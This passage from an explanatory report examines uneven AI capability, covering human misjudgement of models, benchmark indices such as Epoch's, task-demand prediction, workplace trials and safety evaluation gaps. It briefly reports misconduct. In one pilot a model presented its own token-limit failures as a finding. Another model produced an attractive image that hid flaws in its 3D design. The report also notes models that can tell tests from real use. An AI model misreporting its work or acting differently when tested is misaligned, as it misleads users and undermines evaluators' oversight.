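The near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 do not meet the fourth criterion, because the harness discarded the models' reasoning, and they would not show that the failure was lasting. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger on repetition and room to answer, but it has no human comparison. Overconfident guessing on factual questions is real, but its frequency depends too much on the model and the scoring rule to call it a fixed property of language models.

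Miscounting and misjudging positions in pictures come closest to meeting all six. On ActiveVision, people did far better than any model, with or without tools. Visual errors were also the largest group in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning usually did little to reduce them, even in models released after the questions were written. The evidence is still incomplete because ActiveVision's July scores predate the newest models and nobody has tested people on the variants in *Humanity's First Exam*.

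## Can people or tests predict where a model will fail?

Researchers have reported so many miscounts in pictures that a careful user can now expect them. Failures that nobody has reported yet are harder to predict. Users mostly judge a model by the answers they have seen from it, and researchers mostly by its scores on other tests.

### How people judge a model they have tried

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term "jagged technological frontier", measured what happens when skilled people use a model for the wrong task. It studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group, 758 of them according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing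 prompts.

Some of the consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch, a job that suited GPT-4 and was divided into 18 smaller tasks. Compared with those without AI, those with it completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

The other consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail. To solve it, they had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60.0% of those who had GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. Learning to write better prompts evidently did not teach people when to distrust the answers, and may have made them rely on the model more.

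The researchers knew where GPT-4 would fail because they had looked for such a task, but the consultants had to guess. Because this was a single case designed to make the model fail, the result does not show how often consultants meet such cases at work. The experiment appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026). GPT-4 was long out of date by then, so the experiment is useful mainly as evidence about people.

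Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a person and an AI system together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The pair can do better than both only if the person knows which answers to accept. Most of the experiments in the largest review it cites predate today's chatbots, and many used simple classifiers.

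Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these judgments. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again about the first. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, and the survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

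For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. BERT's predictions suggest that people change their estimates more after seeing a wrong answer than a right one. For example, someone who sees a model fail an easy question about color will doubt it on a hard chemistry question, but seeing it pass the easy question makes little difference.

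Using success on one task to predict success on another is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can mislead people about a model. After seeing Llama-2 70B correctly calculate the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. The model also kept track of three players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical match.

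A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who recognizes the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions and gets only right answers. A user who assumes the second model can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, gets a third of the answers wrong.

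To find out whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, with eight models' actual answers. If *b* is a person's confidence that an answer will be right, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for each question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The weight *α* sets how much a wrong answer matters. A user with an *α* of 1 would rely on the model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, and a user with an *α* of 99 only above 99%. GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models at an *α* of 1 (0.569) and the worst at an *α* of 99 (0.379), with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

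Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. GPT-4 came last at the 99% threshold, but the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 and the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions, so its last place could be chance. The scores themselves are more informative than the ranking. With an *α* of 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 means that people would have been roughly 60% confident that those answers were right. This held for every model, large or small. People in the survey saw only one answer from an unnamed model, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may judge it more accurately.

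### The case that one number is enough

If people are poor judges, tests might do better, and a few might be enough, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single underlying component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in many language models' scores on standard benchmarks, and three components for about 97%. A 2023 analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks, led by Ryan Burnell, likewise found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling) explained most of the differences. In Plex, too, the loss on the pretraining data almost perfectly tracked the overall reliability score.

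The research group Epoch AI uses this regularity in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's general capability, *C*, and on the benchmark's difficulty, *D*, and steepness, *α*:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Once Epoch has estimated *D* and *α* from other models, it can predict a new model's score on a benchmark the model hasn't been tested on. If such predictions were always accurate, testing each new model on dozens of kinds of task would waste money.

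This is a good argument about differences between models, but a puzzling failure is a difference between tasks within one model. An invented example shows how one kind of difference can occur without the other.

| Invented scores | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Second test | 10 | 20 | 30 |

To calculate a correlation, you first subtract each test's average, which is 70 for the first test and 20 for the second. Both rows then become −10, 0 and 10, so the correlation is 1 and one factor explains all the variation between the models. But every model still scores 50 points lower on the second test, and if people find the two tests equally easy, all three models have a severe weakness. Neither the correlation nor the factor reflects that 50-point gap, because subtracting the averages removed it.

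A fourth model that scored 90 on the first test would probably score about 40 on the second. Anyone could predict this from the correlation between the two tests, but that correlation was known only after someone had written the second test and given it to three models. It could not have helped anyone decide whether the second test was worth writing.

Weak spots that all models share are therefore the hardest for this method to detect. None of the three coding agents tested on ActiveVision could count the closed loops in a tangle. Every agent would score zero on a test made up of such items, and a test with identical scores adds nothing to the variation that a factor analysis explains. Epoch's formula gives a high *D* to a test that every model fails. The index then treats the failure as a property of the test, so the failure does little to lower any model's *C*.

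The share of variation that one factor explains also depends on which models and tests go into the analysis, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will always show a strong general factor, because the huge ones are better at nearly everything. Among the leading models, the differences between subjects matter more. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Epoch's index for two of them:

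| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | | 167 |

A programmer who chose the model with the higher overall score would have chosen the one that scored lower on programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the overall scores had moved to 169 and 166 by late October. A revision of the index can therefore be larger than the original gap between the two models.

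OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, appeared to have the same weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Users can plan for a weakness that shows up in two versions of a model on different tests. Separate scores for each subject can therefore improve predictions considerably, although they are little help in predicting which individual tasks in a subject will go wrong.

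### Why a good average hides the gaps

The economist Joshua Gans models this problem mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) by treating all possible tasks as points on a line. An AI system has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest ones on either side. The true answer varies randomly between the known points, so the system's errors tend to be larger in the middle of a wide gap. Users know how good the system is on average, but not where the gaps are.

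Under these assumptions, a user's experience is worse than the average gap suggests, because more tasks fall in long gaps than in short ones of the same number. Suppose a line 10 units long has one gap of 1 unit and one of 9. The average gap is 5 units. But a task at a random point has a 90% chance of falling in the long gap, so the gap around a task averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 units. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

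More training adds known points, which shortens the gaps and reduces the average error. But the points are still scattered at random, so some gaps remain much longer than others. Gans also shows that users who can tell where a system is reliable can benefit from it by avoiding the gaps, even if it would not be worth using without that knowledge.

The model is theoretical, and real tasks have no natural order along a line. It also attributes the unevenness to missing knowledge, so it doesn't cover cases like SaliTrap, where models had the relevant fact but did not use it. Its most useful point is that improving average quality does not automatically reveal where the gaps are. Gans told the New York Times reporter Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are." In the same article, the economist Alex Imas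 says that the gaps are closing, which is compatible with Gans's point.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues have tried to provide the map of a model's strengths and weaknesses that Gans's users lack. They had already rated the demands of each test item on their 18 scales. To predict success, they also measure each model's ability on each scale. They give the model items at every level of the scale and plot how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Its ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

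A prediction then compares a model's abilities with a task's demands. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because the task needs a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. The comparison both predicts and explains the failure, whereas an overall score does neither. For instance, DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest doesn't show which problems the model will miss.

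To make predictions, the researchers trained a separate program, called an assessor, on the ratings of items that a model had already passed or failed. Across 15 language models, these assessors predicted success on individual items better than programs that used the text of the question. Their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks that were not in their training data, where prediction is harder and more useful. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, reported an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

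That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model passes 80% of the items, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the items. That forecaster would also miss all the failures, which are what a cautious user wants to know about.

In the profiles, models' abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on their size. Training models to reason before answering improved their quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, their understanding of people's minds. Someone who knows a model's size and training can therefore guess part of its profile before testing it.

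The method might predict some puzzling failures. One of the 18 scales measures how unusual an item is, so a letter shift of two could get a higher rating than the much more common shift of three. The method would then correctly predict that GPT-4 does worse on the shift of two. It would probably miss other failures. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a leading model that failed one prompt usually passed the three similar ones in the same family. All four would have nearly the same ratings, so the method would make nearly the same prediction for each.

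The method also covers only text so far, while most of the remaining easy failures involve pictures. And a language model does the rating, so it could overlook the same features of a question that make the tested models fail.

A model's total score is much easier to predict than whether it will get a single question right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Scales++* (2025) has GPT-4o rate benchmark items on 16 of the same dimensions and uses the ratings to choose small subsets that can stand in for a full benchmark. This saves a lot of computation when comparing models, but a user with one question needs a prediction for that question.

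### Benchmark leaders and real work

Employers mainly need to predict whether a model can do a job. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over parts of his job to AI agents, but they failed all the tasks he gave them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that people should regularly try models on tasks from their own work, because benchmarks keep running into the same limits.

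In October, Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that their work met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff.

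A manager would have rejected all of this work or sent it back. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Lawsen had accused the Apple researchers of much the same mistake, so people can make it too, but an experienced researcher should check for it.

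In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch's own index. The index correctly predicted which models would be among the strongest, at least in October, but it could not predict whether the strongest would meet that standard.

These are a few tasks at a single employer, and the models, unlike a new employee, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Hong and colleagues also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably at the first attempt and Epoch has partly automated it. Removing it was reasonable, but models will keep falling short on a test that drops each task once a model can do it, so the removed tasks are a better measure of progress than the results on the rest.

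The Remote Labor Index similarly tests AI systems on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best system completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in October 2025, and that the best in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 16.1%. Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%, although GPT-5.5 had beaten Fable 5 on ActiveVision when neither could use tools.

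Newer models do not always do better on this index. Gemini 3 Pro completed just 1.25% of the projects, behind much older systems, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. But the index has only 240 projects, so 1.25% is three projects and 2.5% is six, and the order near the bottom means very little. Fable 5's lead is more solid, because it would still have come first with 14.6% if it had failed every project for which it had no result. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building that did not show the flaws in its actual 3D model.

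Margondai and colleagues give reasons besides contamination and poor test design why benchmarks overstate what a model can do at work. Companies often grade their own products, and the length of a task also matters. On a set of research-engineering tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents, so extrapolating from the two-hour result would have given the wrong prediction of which would do better. These models are now old, and the balance has probably shifted since.

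Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultants experiment, thinks the remaining gaps are becoming harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls the new Claude model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and writes that its unevenness is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Fable 5.2 still makes plenty of simple errors on pictures, but his claim about unevenness fits Epoch's results better. It takes someone with experience, reading closely, to spot a badly planned experiment, whereas anyone can check a count of mugs.

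### What poor prediction means for safety

Developers and governments use tests on a sample of tasks to help decide whether a model is safe to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. It also notes that some models can now distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behavior in a test even weaker evidence of how they will behave after release.

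Even accurate results on a perfectly representative sample can miss rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests, the rate might be 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a chatbot that answers 100,000 such requests daily. This limit holds only if users' requests resemble the test items, and they usually don't. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't fix that.

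Unevenness causes a different problem in tests for dangerous skills, where failure is the reassuring result. A model that cannot complete one step of a cyberattack in a test may lack the skill, or it may have failed because of the wording or the harness. A safety team that tested a dangerous skill with only one harness could badly underestimate a model, as GPT-6 Astra's two sets of scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. People who want to misuse a model can also try many prompts and need only one that works, so pass@*k* is a better guide than the average score to what they could get the model to do.

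The safety report recommends several layers of protection, such as safeguards in the product and monitoring after release, so that no decision rests on tests alone. A company deploying a model can do the equivalent by trying it on a sample of the company's own work, having people check the results, and continuing to check after each update. This finds only the failures that occur in the sample, but they are on tasks the company needs done.
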